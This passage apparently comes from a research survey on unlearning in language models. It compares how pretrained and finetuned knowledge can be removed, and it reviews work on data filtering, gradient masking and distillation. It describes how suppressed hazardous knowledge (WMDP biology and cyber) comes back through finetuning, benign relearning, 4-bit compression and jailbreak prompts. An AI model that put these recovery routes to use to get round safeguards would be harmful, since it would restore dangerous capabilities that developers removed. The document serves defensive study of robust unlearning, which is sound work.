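A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain these leftovers. They also show that training a model until it behaves like θ₀ again can leave traces of the finetuning, whereas restoring θ₀ itself removes them all. Huang and colleagues suggest that similar leftovers could let unlearned facts return. But they limit their theory to finetuned knowledge, because its assumptions don't hold during pretraining, so it can't predict how pretrained and finetuned knowledge would differ.

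### Unlearning with only the forget set

Gradient ascent and NPO use the trained model and the forget set, but none of the data that the model should keep. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) examines whether these inputs are enough to produce a model that matches one retrained without the forget set.

Their simplest example is a program that learns a cutoff on a line from points labelled positive or negative. It returns the leftmost positive point. Suppose one dataset has positive points at 3, 5 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9. The program returns 3 for both. If someone asks to delete the point at 3, the new cutoff should be 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. An unlearning method given only the cutoff of 3 and the request to delete 3 can't determine which new cutoff is correct.

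The general theorem covers N datasets that produce the same model but need clearly different models after the same deletion. The unlearning method has to produce the same distribution of outputs for all of them, so it can put a probability of at most 1/N on at least one of the right answers. Radić and colleagues measure the mismatch with a quantity ε, which is zero when unlearning matches retraining perfectly, and prove that

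ε ≥ log N + (α/(α−1)) · log(1 − u)

Here α > 1 is a parameter of the measure of mismatch, and u is a small allowance for randomness in training and unlearning. When u is close to zero, ε is at least about log N. For the support vector machine, a standard classifier, the right answers can be arbitrarily far apart, and no fixed limit on ε works for all datasets.

A learner can avoid the problem by storing more than it needs for its predictions. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more for the cutoff program, given n examples from a line with N possible positions and deletions of up to m examples, where m is at most half of n. The cutoff alone contains log₂(N/n) bits of information about the data, but a model that supports every allowed deletion must contain on the order of m · log₂(N/n) bits. It needs the extra information because the cutoff depends on the next positive point once the leftmost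 is deleted, on the third once both are deleted, and so on.

With 1,000 examples, 16,000 positions and deletions of up to 100 examples, the cutoff carries 4 bits, while exact unlearning needs at least 400 bits. A method allowed to return the wrong cutoff 10% of the time still needs about 314 bits. In another example, which uses ridge regression (a standard way to fit a linear model), the fitted model is the same for every dataset in the family. The model therefore carries no information about which dataset it came from, yet unlearning would need a number of bits proportional to the size of the dataset.

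This matters for language models because the result of retraining depends on the data that remain. Suppose two companies train models that both give 1948 as the founding year of the WHO, and both want to unlearn the same ten documents. In one company's corpus, thousands of other pages mention the date, so a model retrained without those documents would still give it. In the other corpus, the ten documents are the only source, so a retrained model wouldn't. If the two original models were identical, no method that used only the model and the forget set could match the result of retraining for both. Unlearning becomes harder as the right outcome depends more on the retained data.

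The TOFU forget sets contain every text about the chosen authors, so they leave much less to guess. Pretrained facts usually have support in documents that nobody has listed. This could make finetuned facts easier to remove when the goal is to match retraining, though Radić and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of knowledge.

It is unclear how much the theorem limits real language models. They have billions of weights and memorise a lot of their training data, so two different corpora are unlikely to produce the same model. The weights may therefore contain the information an unlearning method needs, but it is not known whether a method can use it. Radić and colleagues haven't yet applied their bounds to modern architectures. Their standard, matching a retrained model, is also different from removing a fact. A method that removed the date in both companies' cases would still fail to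 match retraining in one of them.

The order of training is another piece of information that the forget set doesn't contain. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* proves this for linear regression with more parameters than data. Train two models on the same two datasets in opposite orders, then run gradient ascent with the same forget set on both. After t steps, the average squared difference between their predictions is at least

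C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where C and ρ are positive constants and t is large enough. If ρ is 0.05, this lower bound grows 131-fold in 50 steps. Past some point, at most one of the two models can be close to the retrained one. The theorem doesn't cover methods that use a retain set, and it doesn't predict which order makes unlearning easier. But it does show that a theory based only on the amounts of data, such as the elasticity theorem, leaves out something that can change the result.

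### Starting point, data volume or entanglement

The argument from the old weights supports the explanation that finetuned facts are easier to remove because a recent version of the model lacks them but knows nearly everything else. If this explanation is right, they should be harder to remove when the same finetuning run also teaches a lot of useful knowledge, because returning to the earlier version would lose that knowledge too. The forget-only results partly support this explanation, since a saved checkpoint provides some of the information that the forget set lacks. They also suggest that a fact is harder to unlearn correctly when much of the remaining data supports it.

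The elasticity theorem and the TinyLlama experiments support data volume as the reason some knowledge is harder to remove. If so, the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted with 40,000 documents each should be far harder to remove than facts from TOFU, although both come from finetuning. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of those documents would also matter.

The lower bound on the loss of retained knowledge would support entanglement if its main assumption held. Researchers could test that assumption in an existing model, without new pretraining, by moving the weights in the directions that unlearning takes and measuring how quickly held-out knowledge declines. They would do this for pretrained and finetuned facts that the model knows equally well. A steeper decline for the pretrained facts would be direct evidence of entanglement.

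## Tests of safety measures applied after pretraining

Language models learn some dangerous things in pretraining, such as knowledge that would help somebody make a weapon, and developers usually add safeguards only afterwards. If this knowledge is as hard to remove as well-known dates are, a safeguard may hide it without removing it. Researchers check this by trying to recover the knowledge with prompts or a little further training.

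### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove that knowledge, so that the model can't provide it even when it complies with a request.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama et al., 2026) measured how easily finetuning weakens refusals in four safety-trained models. Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 2% of one set of harmful questions, and to 18% when jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) disguised the questions. Finetuning on ordinary medical instructions raised these rates to 9% and 60%. The rate for direct questions rose in all four models, although the finetuning was only meant to improve their medical answers.

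*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes tests by Jakub Łucki and colleagues on a model that had been through RMU, an unlearning method. Finetuning the model on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning was about as fragile as safety finetuning, because both mostly hide knowledge. In some cases the two are almost the same, since several unlearning methods train the model to say "I don't know" about one subject.

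### Twelve methods on hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a natural test for these safeguards, because the hazardous knowledge it covers comes from pretraining.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, due for presentation in February 2027) compares twelve methods on WMDP and sorts them into three families. Methods such as gradient difference and NPO push the model's predictions away from the original ones, methods such as RMU disturb its internal activations, and the rest train it to refuse.

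Most earlier work had scored models only on multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues also asked for free-form answers and had another model judge whether each contained the correct fact. Llama 3 8B gave the correct fact for 70% of the questions before unlearning, 2% after NPO, 16% after RMU and between 7% and 38% after the refusal methods.

Much of NPO's apparent success, the 2% result, comes from damage to the model. Many of the model's free-form answers were repeated nonsense, and NPO had lowered the scores of all four answer options instead of just the correct one. The researchers repeated the comparison between NPO and RMU on Qwen 2.5 14B, where the difference in damage is even clearer. All values are on a scale from 0 to 1.

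| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| WMDP, free answers | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Following instructions | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| WMDP after further training on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| WMDP after finetuning on unrelated tasks | 0.53–0.70 | 0.32–0.36 |

The two models score about the same on multiple-choice tests of safety and capability, but the model trained with NPO can no longer solve any word problems.

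The rebound to 0.69 and 0.79 is hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues retrained the models on biosecurity texts from the forget set, and the models may have learned some answers from those texts. The retraining test is designed to avoid this problem. The unrelated tasks were mathematics, film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. None of these involves biosecurity, so NPO's rise from 0.36 to as much as 0.70 is good evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the model.

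RMU hardly changed after the same unrelated finetuning, which doesn't fit well with Łucki and colleagues' result. The models and data differed, and the choice of unrelated data may matter a great deal.

Fan and colleagues also tested methods designed to withstand later training. These usually held up better, but they had drawbacks. TAR, which simulates attacks during unlearning, reduced correct free-form answers to zero but also clearly lowered the model's ability to generate useful text on other subjects.

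*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that unlearning can also turn words from the forget set into triggers, so that a harmless question containing one of them gets a worse answer. This might affect legitimate users, such as a biology student who never asks about anything dangerous.

### Benign relearning

Forgotten material can return even when the new training data are harmless and don't contain it, which is called benign relearning. In 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. They then finetuned the model on general descriptions of the characters, and it reproduced the passage.

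In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared how well training on different texts restores removed knowledge. When they gave each model the same amount of training and measured recovery at its peak, most of the advantage of text about a related subject disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well. BLUR, a benchmark from 2025, had shown the strongest recovery after training on closely related text and the weakest after training on unrelated text, which seemed to confirm the obvious explanation that related subject matter causes the recovery. But its sets of text differed in size and each model trained on its whole set, so some models got more training than others.

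They proposed that the form of the sentences matters more than the subject, and measured similarity of form with

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other. "1948" and "1949" differ by one change in four characters, so their similarity is 0.75.

To separate the form of a question from its subject, the researchers made a model unlearn ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tested whether it could give the full names of some of them. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

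With all three unlearning methods, training on questions in the same form restored far more names than training on questions about the same authors, even though only the questions about the same authors contained the names. In one case with gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while a little training on questions in the same form restored the names.

The result fits the idea of a shared inhibitor, here one that responds to the form of the question. Yoon and colleagues' remedy, which follows from the same reasoning, was to rewrite the forget set in many different forms before unlearning. This made the forgetting faster and more resistant to benign relearning, with less damage to other abilities.

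The evidence that form matters this much is weaker for hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining. The direct test used TOFU, whose questions are unusually uniform, whereas dangerous knowledge appears in pretraining data as textbooks, papers and forum posts. For WMDP, the new analysis mainly shows that similarity of subject explains less than BLUR suggested. The analysis also measures recovery by overlap with the original model's wording, so some of the apparent recovery could just be a damaged model producing normal sentences again.

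### Forgetting everything except one subject

Nobody can list every dangerous question in advance, so Sasaki and colleagues turned the problem around. Exclusive unlearning specifies only what the model should keep, such as medicine, and tries to make it forget everything else. The model generates varied text, and training then makes it less certain about that text while also training it on the material to keep:

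L(θ) = λ · E[log p_θ(x)] + (1 − λ) · L(R, θ)

The average E is over texts x that the model produces, and λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Minimising the first term pushes the model towards giving every possible next token the same probability. When its predictions are nearly uniform, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of random text.

Exclusive unlearning worked very well against jailbreak prompts in OLMo 2 7B, reducing the success rates of two sets from 29% and 27% to below 1%. Ordinary unlearning on 40,000 harmful examples stopped the model from answering harmful questions asked directly, but left both jailbreak rates at 42%, hardly better than medical finetuning without unlearning. Exclusive unlearning lowered medical accuracy only from 51% to 48%, but it made the model nearly useless outside medicine, with its score on mathematical word problems falling from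 71% to 0.4%.

Yet the effect did not survive finetuning on a small set of ordinary instructions, after which the model gave harmful answers about 40% of the time. That rate counts harmful answers whether or not they are accurate, so it doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge came back. But so little data could hardly have taught the model these abilities from scratch. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommend it only for models that nobody will finetune afterwards.

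Elasticity would produce this result, but so could a shared inhibitor. Under either explanation, making a model forget more doesn't necessarily make the forgetting last.

### Evidence that unlearning can last

Other work suggests that some pretrained facts can be removed almost permanently. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions about five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They call these "less prominent facts" because they appear less often and are less connected in pretraining data than the most famous subjects. The model should forget 100 of the facts and keep 500 others.

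Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea". It measures the distance between the model's prediction P and this target Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) has an upper limit, log 2. If the model gives the target token a probability q, the total size of the gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − q) with ordinary KL training and q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. At q = 0.001 these are about 2.0 and 0.007. Ordinary KL training therefore begins with large updates that can damage the model, while JSD begins with small ones, which gives training on the retain set time to preserve other knowledge.

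Singh and colleagues counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of a question, both with and without other questions and answers placed before them. Llama 3.2 3B answered at least one version correctly for 76% of the target facts before JensUn and for none afterward. Its accuracy on the facts it was meant to keep fell only from 60% to 56%, and a judge rated its general answers about as good as the original model's.

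They then finetuned the models on other material. The table gives the percentage of target facts the models could answer questions about after the longer of two unlearning runs.

| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated finetuning | After finetuning on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL training towards a refusal | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 11 | 14 | 23 |
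| JensUn | 1 | 3 | 3 |

After a shorter unlearning run with JensUn, finetuning on the retain set brought the model back to 23%, so the method's robustness depends on the length of the run. Singh and colleagues also retrained the model on the forgotten facts from two of the five topics. It then recalled 5% of the facts from the other three, and 15% after much longer retraining. When they retrained it on up to half of the forgotten facts about Salem, it recovered at most one of the rest.

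This result seriously challenges the view that pretrained facts always survive unlearning, especially because refusal training usually leaves facts in place. But it covers only 100 facts in a small model, and the attack may have been weaker than that of Deeb and Roger, who searched for the most effective settings. JensUn also did less well on famous people. With ten people to forget, the model still answered 6% of direct questions and 16% of fill-in questions about them, and with twenty people it answered 17% and 20%. The durability tests used the less prominent facts, so they don't show whether the famous people would stay forgotten.

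If the result holds up, a fact's prominence may matter more than whether the model learned it in pretraining. Dangerous knowledge probably varies in prominence. Some technical details may be rarely mentioned, like the Cod Wars, while general principles of virology appear in thousands of texts and support much else that the model knows.

A 2026 method reports durable results on exactly the kinds of facts that resisted Deeb and Roger. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, analysed the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

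share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is the variation along a direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If retraining recovers 90% of the change along one direction, it recovers only about 4.5% along a direction with a fiftieth of the variation.

Their method removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the minor ones. They combined it with two existing techniques and ran the retraining test on Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares this combination with RMU, in percentages. The original model scored 65.1% on general knowledge.

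| Facts | Method | Before | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event years | RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 56.8 |
| Event years | Combination | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 63.8 |
| Biology hazards | RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| Biology hazards | Combination | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Computer security | RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Computer security | Combination | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

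Guessing gives about 25%, so for event years, the combination had roughly 14% of the original model's advantage over guessing after retraining, compared with 91% for RMU. The loss of general knowledge was small in all three cases. Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates evidently apply to the methods they tested, not to all methods.

Even so, a model can pass the retraining test and still contain the knowledge, and according to the formula, a patient attacker could recover more of it by increasing T. Xiao and colleagues argue that increasing T wouldn't help, because the updates along minor directions cancel out across examples. Researchers who did not develop the method should test this claim with other attacks.

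### How far the weights move

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) looked for a property of the weights that would predict whether forgetting will last. They studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch and tried to remove 500 untypical training images. With several methods, accuracy on these images fell to about 50% but returned to nearly 100% after finetuning on only the remaining images. A classifier that had never seen the 500 images stayed near 50% after the same finetuning, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information left in the models after unlearning.

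The methods that resisted best had moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods that increase this distance, for example by adding random noise to all the weights and then repairing the model on the retain set. The new methods resisted better than earlier ones but had the lowest accuracy on new images.

Distance alone can't be enough, since ruining a model also moves its weights a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested the claim on language models and concluded that it matters more which weights move. Their score is high when the changes fall on weights that are much more active on forget-set text than on retain-set text:

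score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

Here D lists the squared change in each weight, F lists each weight's importance for the forget set relative to the retain set, R lists the reverse, and cos measures how closely two lists align. The reasoning is that finetuning can only change a weight whose input is active. If ordinary text leaves a weight's input inactive, finetuning on ordinary text can't restore that weight. The protection should be weaker against an attacker who has some of the forgotten material, because they can use it to activate those inputs again.

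Across 30 unlearned models, the score's rank correlation with later recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Excluding the models made with the researchers' own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. All 30 models had unlearned TOFU authors, so these correlations apply to facts learned in finetuning.

Chen and colleagues also tested their method, which sets selected weights to zero, on WMDP's computer-security questions. Accuracy in Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 58% to 43%, and finetuning on the retain set did not restore it (42%). However, the model had lost less than half of its advantage over guessing, and its general knowledge score had dropped from 79% to 67%.

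Durable forgetting often comes with a loss of general knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods on WMDP after tuning them all to score close to guessing on the hazardous questions. A method built to resist relearning scored 41% on general knowledge, against 54% for another robust method. *SAUL* proposes a rival method, so this isn't a neutral test.

Research groups also get different results for the same defence. TAR held up well in Fan and colleagues' comparison but added no resistance in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. Fan and colleagues found that smoothing the loss around the unlearned weights consistently helped NPO, while Xiao and colleagues found the benefit small and unreliable. Developers shouldn't rely on a defence shown to work on only one kind of model and attack.

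### Why finetuned test facts can mislead

Many new methods are still tested mainly on facts that researchers have just taught the model. For example, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgotten TOFU facts return more slowly with its method than with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training. This result doesn't show how the method would perform on hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

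Deeb and Roger's results show that a developer who tested gradient difference only on the invented birthdays would conclude that it removes facts, and might release a model with nearly all the dangerous knowledge still in its weights.

Testing unlearning on finetuned facts can also make it look less damaging to the model than it is. Fan and colleagues found that the finetuning step in TOFU and a similar benchmark, MUSE, substantially reduced the model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning took place. If researchers use this weakened model as the baseline, they may miss damage that would show in a model that still followed instructions well.

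Tests on finetuned facts can also underestimate how well a measure removes pretrained knowledge. Developers often compress models by storing each weight with fewer bits. After NPO had removed finetuned material from the MUSE books, compression to 4 bits raised the score on that material from 2 to 30 out of 100. On WMDP, which tests pretrained knowledge, compression left the score after NPO at 0.28. NPO may have changed the weights more in the WMDP run, so that rounding couldn't erase the change. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed correction would make results from finetuned facts apply to pretrained hazards.

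Harmless facts from pretraining, such as event years and less prominent historical facts, are a better substitute for dangerous material in strong recovery tests. Together, these two kinds of facts cover both famous and obscure knowledge. The test items should also be separate from the unlearning data. Chew and colleagues found that models seemed to forget more of what they were meant to forget, and retain more of what they were meant to keep, on the examples used for unlearning than on new examples of the same things. The gap was larger for pictures than for text.

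### Hosted and downloadable models

Whether suppression is good enough depends on what people can do with the model. If a developer hosts a model on its own servers, users can only send it prompts, and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and replace the model if a weakness appears. Knowledge that stays in the weights does little harm if no prompt can bring it out, so exclusive unlearning could be a reasonable safeguard for a hosted medical assistant.

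Even in a hosted model, the suppression has to withstand prompts. Fan and colleagues found that unlearning methods vulnerable to retraining on forget-set material also tended to be vulnerable to jailbreaks, so poor results in retraining tests are a warning sign for hosted models too. Ordinary finetuning can also weaken both refusals and unlearning, so the developer would need to repeat the safety tests after every round of training, and perhaps the unlearning too.

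Some companies let customers finetune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. *PrivUn* (2026), a benchmark for the removal of private data, points out that attackers can use such a service to recover the data. The company can inspect what customers upload, but benign relearning makes harmful uploads harder to detect. If Yoon and colleagues are right about sentence form, a filter that looks for dangerous subjects could let through harmless-looking data that undo the unlearning. Testing the finetuned model before the customer can use it would be safer than relying on the filter alone.

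A developer who releases a model's weights for download loses these controls. Anyone can retrain the model privately, for as long as they like and with many different methods, and the developer can't recall copies already released. Some users will weaken the safeguard by accident when they finetune or compress the model for their own work. The same problem would arise if somebody stole the weights of a hosted model.

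A safeguard on a downloadable model has to withstand attacks that the model's developer didn't think of. Xiao and colleagues' results and those for JensUn give some reason to hope that unlearning can become this strong, but neither establishes that the knowledge is gone. *SoK* found no commercial product in 2025 that claimed to use unlearning. The main alternative is data filtering, which is meant to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material.

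## Tests of keeping knowledge out during pretraining

If unlearning fails because a pretrained model holds facts in places that unlearning doesn't reach, a model that never learned those facts should be much harder to attack, because the attacker would have to teach it the facts instead of uncovering them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for acting on the training data because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining.

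Results from experiments since 2025 are mostly consistent with this prediction, but they test the role of pretraining only indirectly. If filtering keeps knowledge out for longer than unlearning does, that suggests unlearning left some of it in the model, but it doesn't show that pretraining is the reason. The same difference would appear if the model had learned the facts in finetuning and the unlearning had been done badly.

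### Filtering out biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Their filter has two steps:

1. A program searches every document for key terms that a language model took from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this way.
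2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards the documents that it rates as likely to contain unwanted material.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training. However, most of the training data for the two main filtered models was filtered without it, by removing every pretraining document that contained two or more listed terms, 8.4% of the total. The two models differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where the classifier was used for just one of them. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones saw some text twice. Their scores on general tests outside biology didn't drop.

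The researchers also had to change the benchmark, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They used 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, and 1,076 for which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, this method works on activations. It trains a small set of added weights so that activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while those on harmless text stay the same. Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well.

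The filtered models differed from those with existing safeguards once the researchers started finetuning. The main attack trained each model for two passes over the WMDP forget set, a total of 305 million tokens and roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the existing safeguards. A model can learn the answers from this training data, so the second attack, finetuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats, is more informative. The filtered models' scores didn't change under this attack, but circuit breaking soon stopped working, which means it had only suppressed the knowledge.

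Filtering had two weaknesses. Attacks that optimise changes to a model's activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, though not their scores when they rated each answer separately. The models could also use dangerous information in the prompt, and they did well on 1,000 questions about biology papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood attackers who finetuned the model and then included the abstract in the prompt.

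O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by adding altered biology papers to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false claims didn't form a coherent whole because each paper was rewritten separately. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, used consistent sets of documents to implant false facts. The altered papers may also have taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

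### How much finetuning undoes a filter

Filtering can also target single tokens, which spares the harmless parts of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. One version of their method leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder.

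The effect was measured by how much training an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one thirtieth of the full computing budget after document filtering and less than one seven-thousandth after token replacement. The effect grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine.

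Resistance to finetuning varied less. In the largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens of medical text as undoing RMU, while undoing token replacement took 13 times as many. The kind of filter therefore mattered more than the choice between document filtering and unlearning.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering even easier to undo. They removed the fifth of a training corpus with the most medical content, then measured how much finetuning on medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on new medical papers. They also tried two additions to the filter: RMU after pretraining, and one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents every 50 steps during pretraining. The table gives the finetuning needed, in millions of tokens, for each model size.

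| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Gradient ascent usually ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training continued between the ascent steps and could repair the damage. With gradient ascent, finetuning the largest model took 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. This was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining.

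The filter in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as many as the 100,000 that undid the filter here. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap:

- Measure: loss on medical papers falls as soon as a model picks up their style and vocabulary, while answering WMDP questions requires particular facts.
- Target: Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, against 80 in *Deep Ignorance*, so they probably knew less and were easier to match.
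- Attack: Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate.

I expect the measure to matter most. Finetuning the *Deep Ignorance* models with a tuned learning rate and recording both loss and accuracy would show whether it does.

### Keeping chosen knowledge in separate weights

Filtering fails when it misses a dangerous document. Another approach lets the model learn the material but confines it to weights that the developer can later delete. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). During training, a data-dependent mask limits which parts of the network each example can change.

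Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject and call these weights θ_forget. The rest are θ_retain. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text with a label for the unwanted subject changes only θ_forget, because the method sets the gradient for θ_retain to zero.
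- For text that is confidently labelled harmless, the method switches θ_forget off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual.

After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero.

The researchers first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject, and deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled. They measured leakage by asking how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to read to predict Spanish equally well:

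leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens

A 64-million-parameter model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so leakage was about 0.7%. By definition, a filter leaks all of any document it misses. Once the labelled text had established Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish mostly changed those weights too. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

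The second test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general performance, masking removed more biology than either of two filters, the stricter of which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The masked model took 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as after the stricter filter, while relearning after RMU took 13 million. Some of this resistance may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall, since its relearning curve eventually matched that of a filtered model with less training.

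The model in these experiments learned biology in pretraining, from ordinary articles scattered among other text, yet deleting a small set of weights removed much of that knowledge. Knowledge evidently isn't permanent just because it was learned in pretraining. It seems to be hard to remove because ordinary pretraining gives no control over where it is stored, which favours the entanglement and redundancy explanations. However, the evidence is limited to small models and to loss on text, and none of the experiments tested removing individual facts.

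Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module for each restricted subject to every feed-forward layer:

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

Here E₁ is the main network, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. The value of mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else.

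In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules covered virology, computer security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and the removal was much harder to undo by finetuning than unlearning was. One training run was enough for five combinations of subjects, while filtering would need five runs. The finetuning attack used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

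### Traces in old weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test whether a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still keep traces of it.

Researchers pretrained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second on English only. They trained two students to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. When the researchers finetuned the students on Korean, the one that started from the bilingual model's weights learned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model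 did. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

This is strong evidence that a model's weights can hold knowledge that no longer affects its outputs on the text in question. Ordinary unlearning is harder because it has no English-only model to imitate. The experiment tested broad abilities from pretraining but no finetuned facts. Repeating it with invented birthdays taught through finetuning would show whether finetuning leaves weaker traces than pretraining.

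Distilling a model into a fresh student may also remove knowledge that unlearning only hides. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The student learned the wanted abilities from the teacher's outputs but picked up little of the hidden knowledge. With some unlearning methods, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

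Training a new student costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the old weights only partly before distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0.6, for example, the student starts with 40% of each old weight plus some noise. More damage made relearning slower, but repair then took more computing power. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

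The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, which Google had pretrained. The method slowed relearning of WMDP material but lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5%, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the short repair phase, which used text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus.

### Whether earlier is better

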